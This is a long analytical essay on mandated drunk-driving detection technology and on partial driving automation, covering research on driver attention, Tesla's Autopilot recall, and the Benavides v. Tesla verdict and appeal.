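Courts and licensing agencies already order people convicted of drunk driving to fit an ignition interlock, which prevents the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test. NHTSA regards these devices as proven for that group. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving counts more than 5.7 million blocked attempts since 2006 (*In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006*, 2026). One person can account for several of those attempts, and most blocked trips would have ended without a crash, so the count is a poor measure of lives saved.

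Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law directed the Department of Transportation to issue a standard within three years requiring impairment-detection technology in every new passenger car. The technology must monitor driving for signs that the driver may be impaired, measure whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or over the legal limit, or do both. It must work without the driver having to do anything, and it must "prevent or limit" the car's operation if it detects a problem.

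That would shift part of the burden from the drinker and the bar to the carmaker, though drunk driving would remain illegal. Supporters such as MADD (2026) cite an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year once it is in use throughout the country. Drunk driving killed 11,904 people in 2024, so saving 10,000 a year would require a system that stops nearly every drunk driver in nearly every car on the road. Getting it into that many cars would take decades, even if the sensors were perfect.

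NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, explains why the agency has issued no standard for this technology. NHTSA has worked with carmakers since 2008 on one sensor that samples the air around the driver and another that reads alcohol through the skin of a fingertip. No car in production can yet passively detect alcohol at the legal limit by either method. Most cameras now in cars look for drowsiness or inattention. NHTSA also needs a test that gives consistent results for every carmaker, so it has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath.

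Preventing a parked car from starting is fairly simple, but a car that detects at 65 miles an hour that its driver is drunk can't just stop in the lane, and NHTSA hasn't settled on what it should do instead.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA says that even a system that was right 99.9 percent of the time could make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes. If that error rate applied to every trip, the system would make about 227 million mistakes a year, or roughly one per driver.

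Drunk trips are rare by comparison. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. A 99.9 percent accurate system would stop nearly all of them, but it would also stop about 227 million sober trips, so nearly two-thirds of the trips it stopped would be sober. To stop ten drunk trips for each sober one, it could wrongly stop only about one sober trip in 18,000.

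Even with hundreds of millions of false alarms a year, the technology could be justified on cost alone. If each one cost a sober driver $50 in lost time and taxi fares, the total would be about $11 billion a year, while NHTSA puts the cost of deaths in alcohol-related crashes in 2023 at $165 billion. A breath sensor's errors would also probably cluster around people just under the limit, who arguably shouldn't be driving anyway, and would seldom affect someone who hadn't been drinking. A camera that infers drunkenness from the eyes or the steering might make less forgivable errors, for instance by flagging a tired nurse or a driver with a neurological condition.

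But an average of $50 hides enormous harm to a few drivers, such as one on the way to the emergency room or one parked in a blizzard. Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars* raises the possibility that a shutdown could strand people somewhere more dangerous than the road. Sober drivers would bear all of these harms, even though they did what the law asked. The objection resembles that of the gun owner with arthritis who can't pull a stiff trigger.

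For the 1974 model year, federal rules led carmakers to build cars that wouldn't start unless the people in front had buckled their belts. The system addressed a real danger, but buyers hated it, partly because it also reacted to groceries on the passenger seat. Congress banned the requirement before the year was out. A drunk-driving sensor that annoyed each driver once a year could provoke a similar ban, and it would then save nobody.

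### The fight in Congress

Section 24220 calls for a device in the car that reacts to the driver, not for remote control. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch," and many people have taken this to mean that officials will be able to turn off their cars. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reject that reading. The worry about privacy is better founded, because a car that checks its driver for alcohol on every trip may keep a record that an insurer or a prosecutor would want to see.

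In November 2023 the House rejected, 201–229, an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to block money for the mandate. He tried again on January 22, 2026, and lost 164–268. According to Carscoops, 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats to defeat it. That spring, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (Roy, 2026) and *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026) each proposed repealing the section. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted to deny the money for writing the rule and let the department "study" the technology instead. The rest of Congress would have to agree to that change.

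Supporters of the mandate want NHTSA to hurry. In *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, Dingell and Lujan (2025) called it one of the best chances in a generation to save lives on the road. The law is named after the Abbas family, a couple and their three children killed by a drunk driver in Kentucky in 2019.

The original deadline passed in November 2024, and the law allows an extension until November 2027. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critical column, noted that NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule by late October 2026. The agency is usually late. By 2022 it had issued six of the 22 rules that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, all six late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process*. Once a rule is final, carmakers would have at least two years to comply.

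Carmakers may also act sooner because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to add features that address impaired driving and other risky behavior to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. Companies advertise that award, and they can earn it with a system that warns the driver or limits the car's speed, without settling whether a car may refuse to move.

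## Automated driving: whether drivers can keep watch, and what design can do

A person can avoid drunk driving with one decision before the trip, but a driver who turns on partial automation has to keep watching a car that is already steering and braking well. Leaving the burden of safe use on that driver makes sense only if ordinary people can keep watch, or if the threat of blame makes them better at it. If they can't, it matters a lot how much carmakers could help them with sensors, warnings and limits on where the system works.

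### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test from a blank clock face with a pointer that moved in regular steps. People watching it had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps at once, which happened only now and then. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour of a two-hour session, even though the jumps were easy to see and the watchers were trying. Those who got a half-hour break after each half hour kept up their early performance.

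The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they couldn't automate. Those tasks are watching for faults, which people do badly, and taking over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine work. That skill fades without practice, and operators of the most reliable systems almost never get to practice on the job, so they may need the most training.

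Some invented figures, much worse than any real car's, show how this could work on the road. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year with the system on.

| System makes a dangerous mistake every | Mistakes a year | Share the driver catches | Crashes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 miles | 200 | 99% | 2 |
| 500 miles | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 20,000 miles | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |

Drivers get worse at keeping watch as the automated system improves. The most capable system is still the safest, but a moderately capable one is more dangerous than the least capable. It works well enough that drivers pay less attention, yet it still needs their supervision.

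Canellas and Haga relied on this kind of research in their case against carmakers. But watching a road is more interesting than watching a blank clock, and people drive ordinary cars competently for hours, so it matters what drivers do when a car helps them.

### What drivers do when the car is steering

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT lent 29 people in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car's partial automation system, Pilot Assist, requires the driver to keep a hand on the wheel. Analysts watched video of the highway driving and noted when drivers did something that occupied their hands and eyes, such as using a phone, eating or working the dashboard screen. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers reported results for three groups.

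| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: before either update | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B: after the first | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C: after both | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The percentages are shares of driving time spent on distracting tasks. Groups A and B were at first more careful with the system on than with it off, but by the second half of the month they no longer were. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

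The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In the second two weeks, Group A used Pilot Assist for one hour in total and Group B for about 36 minutes, so one driver's behavior on a single trip could account for much of the change. Group C's results are more reliable because it used the system for nearly 26 hours. But that group had only nine drivers, the researchers had recruited people who did a lot of highway driving, and the trainers had stressed the system's benefits to them. Even in Group C, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically clear only in the first two weeks.

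I still put a good deal of weight on Group C, because its drivers had both hands off the wheel only about 2 percent of the time with Pilot Assist on. Volvo's second update had added red icons and more urgent tones for drivers who let go, but these drivers rarely did, so they could eat or use a screen without hearing a warning.

Some drivers say they are comfortable treating their partially automated car as self-driving. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems. The share who said they were comfortable doing this was 53 percent for Cadillac's Super Cruise, 42 percent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise already had a camera that checked where the driver was looking, so a camera doesn't guarantee a wary driver. Super Cruise also lets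 people take their hands off the wheel, and its commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The hands-free driving, the advertising or the kind of person who buys each car could explain the difference.

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Drivers may fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. In 2018 Trent Victor and his colleagues at Volvo published tests in which 76 people supervised a very reliable automated car on a track for about half an hour. Then a stationary car or a large garbage bag appeared ahead, and the system didn't react. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Twenty-one drivers, or 28 percent, still hit the object while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it.

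That is the most worrying result in this literature for anyone who hopes a better camera will solve the problem. But most of the drivers did steer away, and drivers have more to fear from a surprise on a real road than from one on a test track.

Two recent simulator studies are less direct tests. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, 34 people wore eye-tracking glasses in a Peugeot with a projected road. They had no other task, yet while the car drove itself, they looked for long stretches at a tablet showing what the car was doing. The simulated system was Level 3, so looking away from the road was less of a mistake than it would be at Level 2.

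George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested failures of Level 2 automation with 24 drivers at Delft University of Technology. On each run, which lasted under two minutes, the automation steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to correct it. The experiment examined how easily a person can step in. It couldn't measure whether attention fades, because the drivers knew that the system might fail and saw it fail every time. Drivers who had to fight the steering more were less likely to feel that the car understood them, and some complained that it resisted their inputs.

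Resistance to the driver's steering also matters on real roads. Some systems shut off lane centering as soon as the driver steers, which discourages small corrections. On a Tesla, this can leave cruise control running after lane centering has shut off.

### What the car can check

Carmakers have two main ways to check on a driver. The older one is a sensor that detects small turning forces on the steering wheel, which suggest that someone is holding it. The sensor is cheap and works in the dark, but it can't detect where the driver is looking and can miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel.

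The other way to monitor attention is with a camera aimed at the driver's face, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. Software estimates which way the head and eyes point and starts a timer when they turn away from the road. This can detect a driver who keeps a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere, but not one who is looking at an object in the road and waiting for the car to brake.

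IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. Its engineers tested whether each system noticed a driver who was looking down or had busy hands, how soon it gave a warning, and what it did if the driver ignored the warning. They also checked whether the system would run with seat belts unfastened or automatic emergency braking switched off. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) gave one of the 14 systems an acceptable rating, two a marginal rating and 11 a poor one. The detailed scores in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* break down like this:

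| What IIHS tested | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Use only with safety features on | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Only the Lexus Teammate system earned an acceptable rating from IIHS. In every category except monitoring, at least one system scored good, and IIHS president David Harkey said some fixes might need only a software update. This matters for the risk-utility test, because a plaintiff can point to a rival's working safeguard instead of having to invent a safer design. The ratings cover 2021 to 2024 models, and IIHS tested the Teslas before their December 2023 recall.

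### Warnings, slowdowns and lockouts

When the sensor indicates that a driver has stopped paying attention, most systems start with a quiet warning and then escalate. IIHS's ratings call for a visual alert plus a sound or vibration within 10 seconds. By 20 seconds the system should add a third kind of alert or begin to slow the car, and by 35 seconds it should be slowing the car in any case. It should then call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive (a lockout).

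These limits are generous. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 950 feet in 10 seconds and more than half a mile in 35. A system that meets them can stop a car whose driver has fallen asleep but does little about a five-second look at a phone.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people respond to such a sequence. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Autopilot at the time relied on the steering-wheel sensor. Its warnings began with a small icon and a flashing light, then added tones. Finally, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot.

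Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, only 72 of which went past the first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while warnings that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers responded faster, but around the warnings they also looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings escalated. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of alerts in the first week and 43 percent in the fourth.

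This study supports both sides. The threat of a lockout changed drivers' behavior, with nine lockouts in the first week and one in the last. But drivers also learned to nudge the wheel because the system rewarded it. Harkey said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if this is what a system trains people to do, "that's exactly what they'll do." Nobody knows whether many short lapses are safer than a few long ones. The risk of a crash rises the longer a driver looks away, but a driver who looks up for a second between messages may not take much in.

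In the invented example, a $200 monitor was worth fitting if more than one driver in nine stayed inattentive. Four of the 14 drivers in this study were locked out at least once, which would be well over one in nine. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and counting only that driver gives one in 14, which is below the threshold. Data from 14 volunteers who knew they were being filmed can't establish the true share. The example also assumed that a monitor halves an inattentive driver's risk, which no study of crashes has shown.

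### What careful drivers put up with

Careful drivers get warnings too. The Tesla drivers averaged one every three miles. Where the video was clear enough to tell, they already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 52 percent of first-stage alerts, as instructed in the manual, but were not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect.

In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users, some of whom said that Autopilot had shut itself off while they were supervising it. Many also did what a careful driver should and switched the system off themselves when they expected trouble, such as bad weather or an awkward turn. The users came from online Tesla groups and 91 percent were men, so they may not be typical.

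Annoying monitoring can make driving less safe if it leads people to evade it. Some drivers do, including some in earlier interviews by Nordhoff and her colleagues. Elon Musk has also raised the possibility that a driver will switch the system off to read a message in peace, then switch it back on. The European Union addresses this by requiring distraction warnings in all new cars, whether or not automation is running.

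In the IIHS survey, the vast majority of people who had received attention reminders found them helpful, though some also found them annoying. A slim majority of the Autopilot and Super Cruise owners who had been locked out of the system said the lockout irritated them. That burden is much lighter than a gun trigger that some owners can't pull, but it might grow if the camera often misreads sunglasses or certain faces.

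### Keeping the system to its own roads

A carmaker can also stop people from using a system outside the conditions it was designed for. General Motors and Ford let their hands-free systems run only on highways the companies have approved, which the car recognizes from a map. Volvo's manual described Pilot Assist as meant mainly for highways, but the car did not enforce that.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't issue rules, has asked for such limits since 2017, after it investigated the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla drove under a truck crossing a Florida highway in 2016. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of his trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that. The NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways to tell whether drivers were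 paying attention than sensing their hands on the wheel. Five replied with their plans, but Tesla didn't formally answer for years.

After another driver died in much the same way in 2019, Tesla told the NTSB that limits on where a system can be used don't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where they are suitable. This argument leaves the burden of safe use entirely on the driver. It would be stronger if drivers knew the system's limits and nothing tempted them to exceed them. The crash behind the Benavides verdict also happened on a road that Autopilot wasn't designed for.

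A map-based limit is somewhat inconvenient for careful drivers, who lose the feature on quiet country roads where it might have worked well. It stops misuse without having to judge whether drivers are paying attention. But it doesn't help with fog or glare, and it does little for a system like Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is meant for city streets as well as highways. Such a system has to detect when visibility is too poor for it to drive.

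In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it moved to a deeper stage of the investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the suspected defect is that the system fails to detect that its view has deteriorated and to warn the driver properly. If so, even a driver who responds to every warning is at risk, because the warning comes late or not at all.

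### The 2023 Autopilot recall

NHTSA had already spent more than two years on Autopilot. Its staff reviewed 956 reported crashes and found 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. Foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. The staff concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for what the system let people do, leaving what the agency called a "critical safety gap," according to The Washington Times (2024).

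On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled every model it had built with Autopilot. Tesla disagreed with the analysis by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but acknowledged in its defect report that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse," a phrase NHTSA later quoted. The report is notable for product design law because the parts worked as Tesla intended, and the defect was that the design did too little to prevent careless use.

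The repair was a software update that made the warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers used Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose the feature, according to the Tesla news site Teslarati. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99 percent, had been repaired, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a visit to a dealer often leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired.

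Reaching the cars was the easy part. In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy worked. Its reasons included these:

- NHTSA had analyzed 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In five, the driver's own steering seemed to have switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on.
- When the agency's testers kept the camera from seeing the driver, the warnings began no sooner than they had before the recall.
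- Part of the remedy worked only if the owner chose to turn it on, and the owner could turn it off again, as F&I and Showroom's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) reported.

The recall's weakest feature is that the safeguard is optional. It mostly protects the people who choose it, and they are probably the more careful drivers. But twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the update failed, since an update that prevented half of such crashes would still leave the other half. To judge the update, the agency would need the crash rate per mile on Autopilot before and after it.

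### Rules that make carmakers plan for misuse

The United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring, so NHTSA has to argue after the fact that a design is defective. Many other countries apply vehicle rules negotiated through the United Nations. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, covers partial automation. It requires the car to check that the driver is engaged and to warn a driver who has looked away for about five seconds, half the time IIHS allows. If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings must escalate until the car stops itself. Manufacturers must also guard against foreseeable misuse and avoid descriptions that mislead drivers about what a system can do.

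At 65 miles an hour, a car still travels nearly 500 feet within a five-second limit, and drivers could learn to time that limit as the Tesla drivers did theirs. The regulation is too new for anyone to have shown its effect on crashes. It does settle in advance whether a maker has to design for inattentive drivers at all, a question American courts take up separately for each car.

The international standard ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when nothing in a car has broken. According to *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025), the standard defines misuse as use the manufacturer didn't intend. *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (Patel and Jung, 2025) explains that the standard distinguishes two kinds. Direct misuse can itself trigger dangerous behavior by the system,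 as when a driver trusts it in a situation it can't handle. Indirect misuse, such as driving while tired or using a phone, leaves the driver less able to keep the car safe when something else goes wrong.

An engineer who follows the standard works out who will use the system and where, lists the ways people might misuse it, ranks these by likelihood and severity, and tests whether a safeguard reduces the risk. The standard is voluntary in the United States, but a company that follows it has a written list of the misuses it expected, which would make it hard to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen them.

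The word "misuse" can also hide a design problem. In Patel and Jung's proposed simulator test, the car loses the lane markings and prompts the driver to take over, and a driver who needs more than 1.77 seconds counts as misusing the system. Somebody who takes two seconds hasn't disobeyed any instruction, and if ordinary people often need that long, the prompt comes too late.

### Whether partial automation makes driving safer

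So far, independent evidence shows little or no safety gain from partial automation. This matters for these safeguards because a system that prevented many crashes might be worth having even if drivers supervised it badly. IIHS calls partial automation a convenience feature and says there is "no evidence that it makes driving safer." Automatic emergency braking does prevent crashes, but it works whether or not the car is steering itself. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead may also help. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane centering.

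Carmakers sometimes publish much better figures, such as the miles their customers drive between crashes with the system on. These are hard to interpret because people use the systems mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer anyway. If an ordinary car crashed once every million miles in town and once every three million on the highway, a system that had no effect on safety but was used only on highways would appear to make the car three times as safe as it is in town.

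It can be hard to tell what part the system played even in a single crash. In June 2026 a Tesla in Texas ran into a house and killed a grandmother inside. People suspected the self-driving feature, but federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). A camera that checked the driver's eyes might have made no difference.

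The lack of a measured gain weakens a defense that Robertson thought a court would probably accept. In Templeton's example, a system that a tenth of drivers supervised badly still cut crashes from 1,000 to 650, and a drop of that size ought to be visible in insurance claims. The lack of a gain doesn't prove that these systems cause harm, since the gains for attentive drivers and the losses for distracted ones might roughly cancel out, as Peltzman would have predicted. Newer systems may also do better than those the researchers could study.

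## Automated driving: how courts and statutes divide the blame

Courts have to decide who pays for a particular crash, usually one in which the driver looked away while the system steered. They can do this without deciding whether partial automation makes driving safer on average. American juries and judges have reached different answers in cases that look alike. Britain, Germany and the European Union have tried to settle parts of the question in advance by statute.

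### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee worked in Boca Raton, Florida, and lived about 100 miles away in Key Largo. On April 25, 2019, he was driving home in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Away from highways, Autopilot's cruise control wouldn't go above 45 miles an hour, so near the end of the trip, on a dimly lit two-lane rural road called Card Sound Road, McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62. Pressing the accelerator overrode the limit, but the car kept steering.

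McGee was on the phone with American Airlines, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone. He was reaching for it when the car came to a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died, and he was severely injured.

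Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The driver, McGee, told the 911 operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. His car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no warning and didn't brake.

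McGee settled with Angulo and with Benavides's family, who then went to trial against Tesla.

### The safeguards Tesla left out

The plaintiffs' design case relied mainly on two missing safeguards, one to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads and one to keep drivers watching.

Tesla's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee turn it on on roads with stop signs and pedestrians. General Motors was already using maps to keep its own system off such roads, and the NTSB had asked Tesla for similar limits in 2017.

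The driver-monitoring evidence showed that in the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times because he ignored its warnings. Tesla called these shutdowns "strikeouts," and each was supposed to last for the rest of the drive. But McGee often pulled over and shifted into park and back into drive to use Autopilot again. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

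Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, suggested turning Autosteer off for a week after three strikeouts. The proposal is strong under the risk-utility test because it would require little more than a software change and most drivers would never notice it. In the month-long study of Tesla drivers, one person caused most of the lockouts, so a penalty that grows with each strikeout would mainly affect drivers like that.

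The plaintiffs' weakest point was causation. Their experts conceded that people drop phones in ordinary cars, that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and that limiting Autopilot to suitable roads wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating. The plaintiffs answered that a driver without Autopilot would have been less willing to take his eyes off the road. That is plausible, since reaching for the floor is much riskier when nothing else is steering, but nobody can test whether it was true of McGee that evening.

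McGee's testimony helped both sides. He knew that the car wasn't self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and believed it would stop for a parked car. These beliefs are compatible, and together they explain why a driver who accepts responsibility might still reach for a phone.

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The manual contained pages of clear warnings, which McGee hadn't read, and in Florida a person who doesn't read a warning usually can't blame its wording. Bloom let the claim go ahead because drivers could read the manual only on the car's touchscreen, and a jury might decide that Tesla had made it too hard to find. The dashboard messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but didn't mention injury or death, so she regarded them as instructions rather than warnings.

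She also dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because nobody had evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. She dismissed the claim that Tesla had misrepresented Autopilot because Benavides and Angulo had never relied on anything Tesla said.

### Tesla's defense

Tesla's lawyers blamed McGee alone. In the motion they filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) described him as "reckless in the extreme" and made three main arguments:

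- The 2019 Model S wasn't defective, because it met industry standards and no car then on sale had all the features the plaintiffs wanted.
- McGee was the only cause of the crash. He was speeding, he was looking at the floor, and no car would have braked while its driver was pressing the accelerator.
- Making Tesla pay would discourage safety features, since any such feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others.

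The argument about industry standards is good against one part of the plaintiffs' case, their claim that the car should have braked for the Tahoe. Tesla had tested other advanced 2019 cars and found none that could have avoided a crash at that speed. But the plaintiffs didn't need to find one car with every feature, and General Motors already sold a car with a map limit and a camera aimed at the driver.

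McGee's use of the accelerator also matters more to the braking claim than to the others. It overrode the cruise control, but Autosteer kept steering, which let him reach for the phone. The plaintiffs wanted safeguards that would have acted earlier in the trip or on earlier trips.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which other business groups joined, develops the argument that liability can discourage safety features. It points out that nobody claimed every car needs a driver-monitoring camera. It argues that the plaintiffs singled out the Model S because it had Autopilot, so Tesla could have reduced its risk of liability by offering no driver assistance. The Chamber calls the result an "innovation tax."

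Dropping partial automation for fear of lawsuits would be a serious loss if Autopilot prevented many crashes, but the independent evidence shows little or no gain. Carmakers could still sell automatic emergency braking, which has better evidence of preventing crashes.

### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. According to Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric cars, Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

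Tesla owed the plaintiffs damages partly because they were bystanders. In most fatal Autopilot crashes, the driver dies. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that if a jury assigned Tesla the same 33 percent of the blame in a suit by a driver over his own injuries, he would collect nothing in most states, because those states bar recovery by anyone who is mostly at fault. Florida adopted that rule in 2023. The same division of blame could therefore cost Tesla tens of millions of dollars when a bystander sues and nothing when the driver does.

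Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She said the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the judges to rule for Tesla or order a new trial and, failing that, to throw out or at least reduce the punitive damages. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

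Much of the money depends on how the judges read a Florida law that usually limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Bloom multiplied the plaintiffs' whole loss of $129 million, which gives a limit of $387 million, so the $200 million award is allowed. Tesla and its supporters multiply only Tesla's share, which gives a limit of $127.7 million. The Chamber makes a good argument for the smaller limit, which is that under Bloom's method, a company that was 1 percent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

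Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of its compensatory damages. These are the possible results if the finding of liability survives and the compensation stays the same:

| Ruling on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total bill | Bill as a share of the plaintiffs' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's award stands | $200 million | $242.6 million | 188% |
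| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million | 132% |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million | 66% |
| None | $0 | $42.6 million | 33% |

The earlier invented example assumed that every victim sues and wins. Even then, a 33 percent share of the blame was too little to make a maker fit a worthwhile driver monitor without punitive damages. Most crashes never reach a jury, so a company that pays 188 percent of the harm in one case may still pay for only a small part of the harm from all crashes.

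The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects on moral grounds that the jury mostly blamed the driver, so Tesla shouldn't be punished. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the driver's greater fault doesn't show that Tesla behaved decently. Bloom's reason for letting the jury consider punitive damages was that Tesla had known for years that drivers were using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and could have stopped them.

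### When Tesla won

Tesla won both Autopilot cases that went to trial in California in 2023. In April a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a median on a city street in 2019. The airbag broke her jaw. Tesla pointed out that it had told drivers in its manual not to use Autopilot on city streets, and jurors told reporters they thought the company had warned her clearly.

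The October trial concerned a crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at about 65 miles an hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were seriously injured. The plaintiffs said the car had steered itself off the road. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. The jury voted nine to three that there was no manufacturing defect.

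These verdicts are largely compatible with the one in Florida. Hsu was a driver suing over her own misuse, and the Lee jury had to decide whether the car had malfunctioned. In *Benavides*, the car mostly did what Tesla had designed it to do, and the plaintiffs could name the features that would have made it safer. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the main issue as an old question in product law about how far a company must go to make its product foolproof.

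Tesla's most useful win for the appeal came from a Florida state court in February 2025. Jeremy Banner had turned on Autopilot about ten seconds before his Model 3 drove under a truck crossing the highway. He had set the cruise control to 69 miles an hour, 14 over the limit, and the car detected no steering, braking or acceleration from him in the last eight seconds. A trial judge had let his estate seek punitive damages because Tesla hadn't limited Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to watch the driver or warned him properly about cross traffic.

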